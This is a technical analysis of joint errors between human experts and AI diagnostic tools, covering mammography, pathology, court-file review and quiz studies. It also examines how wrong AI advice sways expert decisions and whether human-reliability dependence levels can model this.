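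Some of these tumours didn't show on a mammogram, and doctors found them by ultrasound or MRI. They still count as joint failures in a tally of cancers missed by both readings, but reading the same mammogram more carefully would not catch them. The program and the radiologists shared few false alarms. Among 454 women without a recurrence, the program raised 28 false alarms, and the radiologists had read 25 of those mammograms as negative. So the radiologists would have been a good check on the program's false alarms but a poor one on its missed cancers.

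In the largest study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) ran an AI program on 257,671 Danish mammograms and followed the women for up to two years. There were 2,041 cancers. The researchers set the program's threshold to match the first radiologist's sensitivity, so the program and the radiologist each found 1,301 cancers and missed 740. If their misses were independent, the expected number of cancers missed by both would be 268.

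The main results don't give the number of joint misses, but they do allow a lower limit. Of the cancers, 562 were *interval cancers*, which came to light between screening rounds. The first radiologist missed 523 of these and the program missed 423. Since there were only 562, both must have missed at least 523 + 423 − 562 = 384. The radiologist therefore missed at least 52% of the cancers that the program missed, compared with 36% overall. (If the misses were independent within the interval cancers and within the rest, the figure would be about 59%.)

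In the bowel study, the endoscopists' first diagnoses and the AI's were both wrong about twice as often as expected by chance. A spine X-ray study in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* also used a real AI, but its overlap was almost exactly at chance, with 14 joint errors against 13.6 expected. It used only 12 X-rays, so it can't rule much out. The other five studies in that paper simulated the AI. Their overlap partly reflects which cases the experimenters chose for the AI to get wrong, so an analyst shouldn't treat it as a fact about AI.

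Where there are enough real readings to judge, joint errors occur roughly 1.4 to 3 times as often as they would by chance. The lower ratios come from tasks with high error rates, as expected from the arithmetic.

### Too few joint errors

The invented table has a thousand cases, but its estimate of *k*(wrong) depends on only 48 AI errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 41%. The interval for kappa runs from about 0.05 to 0.24, and the one for the double-fault rate from 0.8% to 2.2%. The data show that the errors overlap more than they would by chance, but how much more is very uncertain.

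Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital run a test like this before adopting an AI. In their example of 1,000 cases, clinicians err on 9.5%, the model errs on 7.5%, and both err on 1.5%, compared with the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent. They suggest rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times that expected rate. An audit of 1,000 cases can catch a bad pairing, but they calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of such audits, and 60% of audits of 20,000 cases.

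Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%, because kappa is unreliable when errors are rare. With few trials, kappa also tends to be too low, since it is zero whenever one party happens to make no errors. This is good advice for comparing strategies but less useful for a safety estimate, because making the cases harder changes the rate the analyst wants to know.

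A better way to save effort is to run the AI on a large archive with known answers, then give reviewers all the cases it got wrong, mixed with a random sample of those it got right. Estimating a *k*(wrong) of 27% to within 5 points takes about 300 AI errors. At an AI error rate of 4.8%, the AI would have to process about 6,300 cases to produce that many, but reviewers would read only the errors and the sample. The mixture shouldn't contain so many difficult cases that reviewers become unusually alert.

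Repeated readings can make a sample look bigger than it is. The bowel study has over 10,000 readings, but the AI was wrong on only about 136 clips. The confidence interval should come from resampling clips as well as readers.

### Joint errors that never reach the table

Cases that both the reviewer and the AI get wrong are the most likely to go unnoticed. In the head-scan study, the researchers rechecked only the scans that at least one of two radiologists or three AI programs had flagged, and counted the other 3,517 as normal. If five of those scans contained a bleed, the joint misses for Aidoc and the on-call radiologist would rise from 7 to 12, and *k*(wrong) from 41% to 55%.

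Without patient follow-up, the Danish study would have lost all 562 interval cancers and, with them, at least 384 joint misses. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that its follow-up was too short to identify interval cancers. But follow-up can also overcount misses, since some interval cancers may have been too small to see at screening or not yet present.

The problem is worst when the reviewers' own readings serve as the truth. The reviewer then has an error rate of zero by definition, and so does the pair. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, gives a formula for what such a study conceals:

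true sensitivity = *Se*(AI) × *Se*(H) + (1 − *Sp*(AI)) × (1 − *Se*(H))

*Se*(H) is the share of diseased teeth that the human reader finds. *Se*(AI) and *Sp*(AI) are the AI's sensitivity and specificity when judged against that reader. Suppose the reader finds 70% of diseased teeth and the AI scores 90% on both measures. The AI's true sensitivity is then 66%, and the reader and the AI both miss the same 27% of diseased teeth. The formula assumes that the AI treats the teeth the reader missed like healthy ones. According to the review, the AI would do worse if it shared the reader's blind spots and better if it found some of what the reader missed, but the reader's labels can't show which is the case.

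### Case selection, leaks and human noise

Test sets often contain a larger share of hard cases than ordinary work does. In the running example, a fifth of cases are hard, joint failure is 1.1% when the reviewer and AI work separately, and the ratio to chance is 2.2. If half the test cases were hard, joint failure would rise to 2.6% and the ratio would fall to 1.6. Those test figures would not apply to the field, but the error rates within the hard and easy groups would, so an analyst should report those rates and reweight them by the case mix in the field.

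Some studies select cases by who got them wrong. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, test two AI models on cancers that both radiologists had missed, which gives the AI's error rate on cases people got wrong. An event tree needs the reviewer's error rate on cases the AI got wrong. In the table of 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong on 15% of the reviewer's errors, but the reviewer is wrong on 27% of the AI's errors. Converting one rate into the other requires both overall error rates. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* concerns cancers where the AI and the readers disagreed, and disagreements alone can't give a joint failure rate.

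The two sets of answers also have to be separate in practice. In the third-reader study, radiologists learned the software's results at meetings held to settle disagreements, which may have affected how they read later mammograms. The clinician's answer can also influence the AI's. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. The language model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. If the case notes contain a clinician's opinion, the AI's answer isn't independent of it.

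People also make random slips, which lower the measured overlap. Suppose 40 of the reviewer's 85 errors in the invented table are slips that could have happened on any case. Only about 2 of them would fall on the AI's errors by chance. The reviewer would probably repeat the other 45 errors, and 11 of those fall on cases the AI also gets wrong. Kappa for these 45 alone is 0.20, compared with 0.14 for all 85. Tan and colleagues' correlations are probably too low for the same reason, since only two or three people on average judged each image.

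With a single reviewer, the slips don't bias the estimate of joint failure, because slips happen in real work too. They matter when someone proposes adding a second reviewer, who would be unlikely to repeat the 2 joint failures due to slips but could well repeat many of the other 11. To tell the two kinds apart, the experimenter needs several people to read each case, or the same person to read it twice.

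## Measuring how wrong advice changes expert decisions

When a reviewer and an AI work separately, their answers show how often both would be wrong if the advice had no effect. To measure the effect, researchers run a *reader study*, in which experts judge a fixed set of cases with and without the advice. If the AI is right on some cases and wrong on others, the study gives four error rates for the experts, with and without advice on each kind of case.

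| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI gets wrong | *k*(wrong) | *q*(wrong) |
| Cases the AI gets right | *k*(right) | *q*(right) |

The influence of wrong advice is *q*(wrong) − *k*(wrong), which is 28 points in the running example. A study that lacks *k*(wrong) can't separate influence from shared difficulty.

All joint failures come from the top row, but the bottom row is a useful check. If readers happen to be more reluctant to recall patients in the session with the AI, they will miss more of the cancers the AI missed, which could be mistaken for influence. They will also miss more of the cancers the AI found, and those extra misses will appear in the bottom row.

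### Design choices that change the answer

When the same people read the cases twice, most of the studies below leave two to six weeks between readings, because remembering the first answer hides the advice's influence. If everyone reads without the AI first, practice or a change in how strictly they judge can also look like an effect of the advice. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, avoided this by giving each radiologist the AI on half the cases in one session and on the other half in the next.

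Experts also change their minds for no clear reason. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, reanalysed a British trial of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (CAD, or computer-aided detection). Fifty readers judged 180 cases with and without the software. It had no significant effect on their average performance, yet about 28% of their recall decisions differed between the two readings. Some of these changes may be random, so counting every right answer that becomes wrong can overstate the software's influence. Random slips affect both *k*(wrong) and *q*(wrong), so they largely cancel in the difference.

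Researchers can use the AI's natural errors or plant false ones. If they plant errors at random, the cases with wrong advice are no harder than the rest, so *k*(wrong) equals *k* and the advice's influence accounts for the whole gap. This design isolates influence but predicts reviewers' error rates in practice poorly, because the AI's natural errors tend to fall on hard cases. In the running example, a reviewer who gives up 36% of right answers after wrong advice would err on 42% of cases with planted errors (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.36), compared with 50% of cases with natural ones. The 36% could also depend on difficulty. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) mentions a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

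Planted errors are also usually far too common. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 members of the public ten attempts by an AI drawing tool, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid for the tool's help on tasks that paid 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If experts react the same way, a study in which 30% of the advice is wrong will understate the influence of an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases.

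Test sets also contain far more disease than ordinary work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a reading list enriched with cancers may shift a radiologist's threshold for recall without the radiologist noticing. Comparing the same cases with and without advice removes much of this problem, since the prevalence doesn't change. But the advice could still have a different effect in a clinic, where cancers are rare. Readers in a study also know that someone will score them and that their mistakes won't harm patients, so they may try harder or care less, and no calculation can correct for that.

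### Cancers the software doesn't mark

The British trial contained too few cancers that the software had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled a set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. They wanted readers to use the software as they normally would, so they didn't mention that it performed unusually poorly on this set. Ten of the 20 readers later filled in a questionnaire, and four of those ten thought the software hadn't missed a larger share of cancers than before.

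These readers missed so many cancers that the researchers ran a second study, in which 19 other readers judged the same cases without the software. Together the two studies give all four rates:

| Cancers | Missed without software | Missed with software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 marked correctly | 10% | 19% |
| 11 marked only in the wrong place | 34% | 47% |
| 9 not marked at all | 54% | 79% |

For the 20 cancers the software missed, *k*(wrong) is 43% and *q*(wrong) is 61%, so influence appears to be 18 percentage points. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without the six most doubtful ones, the miss rate for unmarked cancers still rises from 46% to 67%.

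However, the readers with the software also recalled fewer healthy women, and their odds of recalling a cancer were about half as high, both for the cancers the software marked correctly and for those it missed. That could mean that the group with the software was stricter about whom it recalled. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The best evidence that the software influenced readers comes from the cancers with no mark at all, where the odds of recall were more than two thirds lower.

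The contribution of shared difficulty depends on the case mix. In this test set, unaided readers missed 32% of all cancers, so shared difficulty adds 11 points (43% − 32%). If the software had missed only 10% of the cancers, as an earlier evaluation found, unaided readers would have missed about 13% of all cancers. Shared difficulty would then add 30 points, and influence would still add 18.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with a current commercial AI. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then read them again with the AI six weeks later. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median miss rate rose from 29% to 61%. That 32-point increase is larger than the one in 2004, and this time the same people did both readings.

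The readers did better with the AI on 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly marked. They recalled 79% of these women unaided and 61% with the AI. Perhaps the marks showed them exactly what to examine and dismiss. But everyone read without the AI first, so the readers may also have become stricter about recalls between sessions. Recalling fewer women overall would produce both results. The recall rates for correct advice would help to decide between these explanations, but the conference abstract doesn't give them. If the readers also recalled fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, a stricter threshold would be the more likely explanation.

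Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. Readers may search an unmarked image less carefully, or they may see something ambiguous and take the missing mark as reassurance. Taib and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that, on cancers the AI had missed, readers fixated 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. The fixation rate was only 6% lower with the AI, but the miss rate doubled. Reassurance may therefore matter more than careless searching, although a small lapse in searching the area around a tumour could be enough to miss it.

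### Wrong categories and false marks

The most widely cited experiment on wrong AI advice can't separate the influence of the advice from the difficulty of the cases. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

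| Radiologists | Wrong rating after right advice | Wrong rating after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 80% |
| Moderately experienced | 19% | 75% |
| Very experienced | 18% | 55% |

These are *q*(right) and *q*(wrong). Both unaided rates are missing because nobody read the mammograms without the AI, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging noted. Each radiologist saw wrong advice on 12 mammograms and right advice on 28 others, so the two rates come from different images. The gap between them also includes the benefit of right advice, so it would overstate the harm of wrong advice even if the two sets were equally hard. Reviews nevertheless often describe the gap as a fall in accuracy, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* incorrectly adds that the images were identical.

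The effect is probably still large, because an 80% error rate would be very high for unaided radiologists, even inexperienced ones, unless those 12 mammograms were unusually difficult. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives another reason not to apply the figures to practice. The readers were responding to what they believed was a new AI product, but no real system was involved.

A later experiment used subtler errors. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, had six radiologists read 200 mammograms, first unaided and then with an AI, at least a month apart. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. When the advice came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings with altered advice (36%). When they had already given an answer, they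 switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%).

The 34% is a share of all readings with altered advice, including those where the radiologist's first answer was wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an unaided accuracy of 86.2% on the cases with unaltered advice. If first answers were equally accurate on the cases with altered advice, about 39% of the correct ones became wrong. Because it relies on that assumption, the 39% is only a guess at *k*(wrong), the rate an analyst most needs.

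False marks are a different kind of error, because the reader can look at the marked spot and reject it. Kim and colleagues tested this with nine radiologists and 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one spot that a commercial AI had mistaken for an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The errors were natural, and the same readers judged the same spots with and without the AI's marks, so the study separates influence from shared difficulty. A recommendation for a follow-up scan on one of these spots is an error with consequences:

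| Radiologists | Needless follow-up without AI | Needless follow-up with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Only the inexperienced group's recommendations changed significantly. Right advice raised the share of real aneurysms this group found from 69% to 100%. The study would also need healthy spots that the AI correctly left unmarked to give an error rate after right advice that is comparable with the table. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons even if they doubted them.

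Some results suggest that readers distrust AI more than they distrust people. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied screening in which a second reader reviews the first reader's opinion. After a wrong first opinion, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from an AI rather than a radiologist. This may reflect healthy scepticism, or the AI's errors may have been easier for a person to spot, since two radiologists tend to struggle with the same images. The study has no unaided rate for the second reader, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

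An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues held the advice constant. People wrote all of it, but the researchers labelled some as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice lowered accuracy whatever the label. This suggests the advice's content matters more than its source.

Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with recommendations from a systematically biased AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes the result: the advice lowered diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. This is evidence that the advice influenced clinicians, but a biased AI can still be right on many cases, so an analyst would need the results split by whether each recommendation was right to estimate *q*(wrong).

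### Pathologists under time pressure

Many expert judgments are numbers, and advice can shift a number without replacing it. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI's estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%. She has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. If her first estimate was correct, she has taken on half of the AI's error. Whether this counts as a joint failure depends on how large an error has to be to matter.

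In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. Half the images in each round had a time limit. Performance improved overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

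If the 7% is a share of all estimates, it understates the chance that wrong advice misleads an expert who was right. For example, if the AI were wrong on 30% of images and experts were right on 70% of those, wrong advice could mislead a correct expert in only 21% of estimates, and the chance would be a third. However, some experts would have changed their answer after two weeks anyway, so the advice did not cause all of the changes.

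The experts also seemed to give the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate, and more under time pressure. These weights come from a regression that predicts the final estimate from the other two, and Rosbach and colleagues take them as evidence of anchoring. But such a regression can give the AI weight even when it has no influence. Suppose an AI is always exactly right, and a pathologist who never sees its output makes two estimates that scatter independently around the truth. The AI's estimate is then the best predictor of her second estimate, so the regression gives the AI all the weight and her first estimate none. Time pressure could raise the AI's apparent weight in the same way, by making the experts' own estimates less reliable. A control group that made both estimates without the AI would show how much of the weight comes from the AI's influence.

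In an earlier experiment on the same task, the AI sometimes repeated a pathologist's wrong estimate. *What's the Difference?* (2026) reports that this reinforced the error. The researchers called this effect *false confirmation* and found that time pressure weakened it. Advice can therefore do harm even when the reviewer is already wrong, by removing the chance that they will correct themselves.

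For most deployed systems, the available evidence still reports only overall performance. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight pathologists on 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it. These figures don't show what happened after wrong advice, but they do mean that joint failures made up at most 8.3% of the readings with AI, since that was the rate of all wrong final decisions.

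### Physicians advised by language models

Large trials of language models in medicine have mostly tested whether access to a model helps. *AI Consilium* describes one trial in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and a 2026 trial in which a model improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Neither result shows how the model's errors affected the diagnoses.

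*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* (2026) comes closer to measuring how wrong advice changes expert decisions. Radiologists diagnosed 500 cases from the findings in brain MRI reports, alone and with the model DeepSeek-R1. They changed 128 diagnoses, 104 of them correctly and 24 wrongly. If all 24 had been right before, 6% of the correct diagnoses became wrong, but that percentage includes cases where the model was also right. If the model was wrong on a fifth of the cases the radiologists had right, and all 24 changes followed its errors, its wrong answers would have misled them in 31% of those cases.

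The harm from misleading output is more obvious in beginners. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), early-stage radiology residents were nearly half as accurate on breast cancers with wrong advice as with right advice, while advanced residents did equally well with both. This difference again combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased output greatly reduced the benefit.

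*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without it. The paper says correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, but that is possible only if unaided accuracy was 10% or lower. The figure is more likely an odds ratio. If unaided accuracy were 60%, for example, a tenfold increase in the odds would raise it to 94%.

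A language model's errors might be more persuasive than an incorrect mark on an X-ray because they are written in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Court files and quiz questions

The default-judgment study separates influence from shared difficulty without a washout period. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review the same set of cases with or without the AI. Comparing the two groups on cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong gives *k*(wrong) and *q*(wrong), and comparing them on cases where it was correct gives the other two rates.

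Averaged over the seven legal requirements in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, the AI was wrong 7.3% of the time, unaided students 11.6% and assisted students 6.3%. Assisted students caught most of the AI's errors, so both were wrong in less than 3.7% of decisions. This means at least 2.6% of assisted decisions were wrong even though the AI was right. The rate at which both were wrong could still be several times the 0.8% expected if the AI and unaided students erred independently.

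This result is better than those of most of the medical studies, and the task may explain why. Each recommendation cited the passage or table it relied on, so a student could check it against the file. A radiologist has no such passage to consult when an AI leaves a tumour unmarked. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, whereas court staff spend about four minutes, so staff might catch fewer errors.

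In the quiz tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced players answered in teams, then saw suggestions from two AIs and gave a final answer. Teams that started out wrong failed to adopt an available correct answer 3.9% of the time, but this rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with their wrong answer. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

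The jump from 3.9% to 64.5% probably overstates the effect of the AI's agreement. In about half of all cases, the teams had no answer or weren't confident in one, and they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. An AI can agree with a team only if the team already has an answer. The questions may also differ, since a wrong answer given by both a team and an AI is likely to be an attractive one. A fairer comparison would use teams that were equally confident in wrong answers that neither AI gave.

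Because the teams committed to an answer first, the study has unaided and final answers to the same questions. It lacks the four rates in their usual form because the two AIs often disagreed, and the advice as a whole was then neither right nor wrong. As with false confirmation, the main lesson for an event tree is that advice can also keep a team from correcting a wrong first answer.

### Has the effect changed?

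The table collects the error rates that bear on the question, along with those of the bowel study described earlier.

| Study | Error | *k*(wrong) | *q*(wrong) | *k*(right) | *q*(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues (2004) | Missed cancer | 43% | 61% | 10% | 19% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | Wrong category | – | 80% | – | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | Wrong category | – | 55% | – | 18% |
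| Kim and colleagues, inexperienced | Needless follow-up | 33% | 73% | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues, very experienced | Needless follow-up | 37% | 30% | – | – |
| Taib and colleagues | Missed cancer | 29% | 61% | – | – |
| Taib and colleagues | False alarm | 79% | 61% | – | – |
| Bowel study | Wrong diagnosis | 48% | 58% | 14% | 5.5% |

There is no sign that experts have become better at resisting wrong advice. The effect on missed cancers was bigger in the 2026 mammography study than in the 2004 study, and the 7% rate in pathology is within the 6% to 11% range that Rosbach and colleagues quote from a 2012 review of older decision aids. But the studies differ so much in task and design that a moderate change in either direction wouldn't show. Influence ranges from −18 to +40 points in the table, and most of that spread comes from the type of error and the readers' experience.

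A better AI is wrong less often, which lowers *p*, so joint failures can become rarer even if reviewers don't catch a larger share of the errors. But *q*(wrong) need not fall, and could rise as reviewers come to rely on the AI more.

### Does experience protect?

In most of these studies, experienced readers follow wrong advice less. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, when wrong advice came first, the least experienced pair followed it in 42% of readings and the most experienced pair in 30%. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In the brain MRI study, junior radiologists changed 30% of their diagnoses and senior ones 21%, although most changes in both groups were improvements.

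Part of this is skill, because an experienced reader has a lower *k*(wrong) and so makes fewer errors after wrong advice even if equally suggestible. If wrong advice overturned 40% of right answers in every group in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, unaided error rates of 67% for the inexperienced and 24% for the very experienced would produce the observed 80% and 55%. The study by Kim and colleagues avoids this problem, because its three groups made similar numbers of needless recommendations without the AI and only the inexperienced group made many more with it. This is good evidence that experience protects readers from being swayed by wrong advice, but each group had only three radiologists.

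*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023) found almost the same average error among radiologists with low and high experience of such software, 0.05 and 0.06. This is weak evidence that experience makes no difference. The standard deviations were above 0.8, which suggests that overdiagnosis and underdiagnosis counted in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average, so the two groups could have made very different numbers of errors.

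Expertise can also make people less likely to correct an error. In the quiz tournament, the strongest teams were particularly likely to keep a wrong answer that an AI had confirmed.

Experience may protect only against advice that a reader can inspect. Very experienced radiologists dismissed the AI's false aneurysm findings, and in the study by Dratsch and colleagues they were much less inclined than beginners to follow suggestions that were too high. Yet the readers in the 2026 mammography study had a median of 14 years' experience, and their miss rate still doubled when the AI left a cancer unmarked. An editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), draws the same contrast. An expert can examine and reject a false mark, but a missing mark gives no reason to look again. The mammography study had no inexperienced group,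 so beginners might have done even worse. But for missed findings, an analyst has little basis for assuming a low *q*(wrong) just because the reviewers are senior.

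## Testing whether a dependence level can represent an anchored reviewer

An anchored reviewer is one whose judgment moves towards the advice they see. A single THERP level can represent such a reviewer only if they copy the AI on a random share of cases and ignore it on the rest. Most readers in the studies above don't seem to do this. They follow right and wrong advice at different rates, and some do better after wrong advice than alone, which no level allows for. A level can still serve as a rough upper estimate of joint failure if the analyst applies it only to cases where the advice is wrong.

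### A reviewer who copies at random

Suppose a reviewer tosses a weighted coin before each case. With probability *d*, they adopt the AI's answer without looking further. Otherwise, they judge the case as if there were no advice.

After wrong advice, copying always produces an error, and judging alone produces one at the unaided rate for those cases:

*q*(wrong) = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *k*(wrong)

After right advice, copying never produces an error:

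*q*(right) = (1 − *d*) × *k*(right)

These are THERP's equations for the two branches, so the degree of dependence is just the probability of copying. To get the error rate of all final decisions, weight the first line by *p* and the second by 1 − *p*, then add them. The copied cases contribute *dp*. The rest contribute (1 − *d*)*k*, because *k* is the average of *k*(wrong) and *k*(right) with the same weights. So

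*E* = *dp* + (1 − *d*)*k*

however much shared difficulty there is.

This is the same weighted average as before, and it can never be lower than the smaller of the two error rates. In the running example, it falls from 10% at zero dependence to 5% at complete dependence. The team makes the fewest errors when the reviewer copies everything, which leaves no reason to employ a reviewer.

That description of how people work with AI could be right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Random copying would produce that result, but so would choosing poorly when to copy.

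Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show how much the selection matters. They divide cases into types and let the weight on the human's judgment differ between types. One of their examples has two equally common types. The human's average loss (a general measure of error, which can exceed 1) is 1 on the first type and 0.5 on the second, and the algorithm's is 0.35 and 0.65. If the human's judgment gets 90% of the weight on the first type and 10% on the second, the team's loss is 0.79, which is worse than either member alone. If it gets 25% on the first and 75% on the second, the loss is 0.53. The average weight is 50% both times, so an analyst who knew only that average could not tell the two teams apart.

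If the types differ more, the same 25% and 75% produce a team that is more accurate than either member. This requires each member to be more accurate than the other on at least one type. In the running example, the AI is more accurate than the reviewer on both hard and easy cases, so no choice of weights for those two groups could bring the team's error rate below the AI's 5%. To do better, the reviewer would have to tell good advice from bad within a group.

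Some human-AI teams make fewer errors than either member alone. In the default-judgment study, assisted students had an error rate of 6.3%, against 7.3% for the AI and 11.6% for unaided students. In the bowel study, assisted endoscopists had an error rate of 20%, against 27% for the AI and 23% for unaided endoscopists. No value of *d* between 0 and 1 can produce either result. But the students' one-point margin over the AI could be luck, so the overall error rates alone aren't enough to decide whether a dependence level can represent an anchored reviewer.

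### Estimating *d* twice

A stricter test uses the four error rates from a reader study. Solving each equation above for *d* gives

*d* after wrong advice = (*q*(wrong) − *k*(wrong)) / (1 − *k*(wrong))

*d* after right advice = 1 − *q*(right) / *k*(right)

The first is the net share of right answers that wrong advice makes wrong, and the second is the net share of wrong answers that right advice corrects. If the reviewer copies the advice at random, the two shares are equal, apart from sampling error. If they clearly differ, no single dependence level can represent the reviewer.

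The reviewer in the running example fails this test. The wrong-advice cases give a *d* of 36% and the right-advice cases give 16%. The overall error rate, which is 10% with or without the AI, implies a *d* of zero.

As before, both baselines have to come from the same cases as the final answers. Using the bowel study's overall unaided rate in both formulas would give 45% and 76% instead of 19% and 61%.

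If a study records people's first answers, a version of the test can use two measures that many researchers already report. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that they keep after wrong advice. A random copier scores *d* on the first and 1 − *d* on the second, so the two must add up to 1. A total above 1 means the person changes their mind more readily when the AI is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* treats the two measures as separate dimensions of reliance, which they can't be if a single *d* determines both.

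In the bowel study, endoscopists kept 64% of their right first answers after wrong advice. When the advice was right, their error rate fell from 14% to 5.5%, so they must have corrected at least 61% of their wrong first answers in those cases. The two rates add up to at least 1.25.

### Results from the reader studies

None of the studies reports a value of *d*. The values in the table are new calculations from their published rates, rounded to the nearest THERP level.

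In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide who needed a follow-up scan. The first session had no AI, and in the others a supposed AI was wrong about 4 patients with cancer and 8 without. With wrong advice, the five radiologists in the analysis missed 33.0% of those cancers, up from 2.7%, and their false alarms rose from 51.4% to 86.0%.

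| Study and error | *d* after wrong advice | *d* after right advice | Nearest level (wrong advice; right advice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel study, wrong diagnosis | 19% | 61% | Moderate; high |
| Alberdi and colleagues, missed cancer | 32% | −90% | Moderate or high; none |
| Alberdi and colleagues, needless recall | −6% | 50% | Zero; high |
| Kim and colleagues, all readers | 19% | 75% | Moderate; high or complete |
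| Kim and colleagues, inexperienced | 60% | 100% | High; complete |
| ECG study, wrong diagnosis | 12% | – | Moderate |
| Taib and colleagues, missed cancer | 45% | – | High |
| Taib and colleagues, false alarm | −86% | – | None |
| Bernstein and colleagues, missed cancer | 31% | – | Moderate or high |
| Bernstein and colleagues, false alarm | 71% | – | High |

In all five rows with both values, the two disagree by at least one level.

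The bowel study is the best evidence, because it used a real AI and has over 10,000 readings. To match the *d* of 61% from the right-advice cases, the endoscopists would have had to be wrong on 80% of the wrong-advice cases, but they were wrong on 58%. Part of the gap between the two values of *d* may come from taking a second look at the video. If a second look alone would correct 18% of wrong diagnoses in both sets of cases (the share corrected after wrong advice) and make no right diagnosis wrong, *d* becomes 52% for right advice and 31% for wrong advice, which are closer but still about 20 points apart.

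The 2004 mammography studies by Alberdi and colleagues come closest to supporting THERP. When the software left a mammogram entirely unmarked, readers using the software missed 79% of the cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it. On unmarked mammograms of healthy women, readers using the software recalled 6%, compared with 12% for readers without it. These figures give *d* values of 54% and 50%, so "high dependence" seems to describe how readers respond to an unmarked image, whether or not it contains a cancer.

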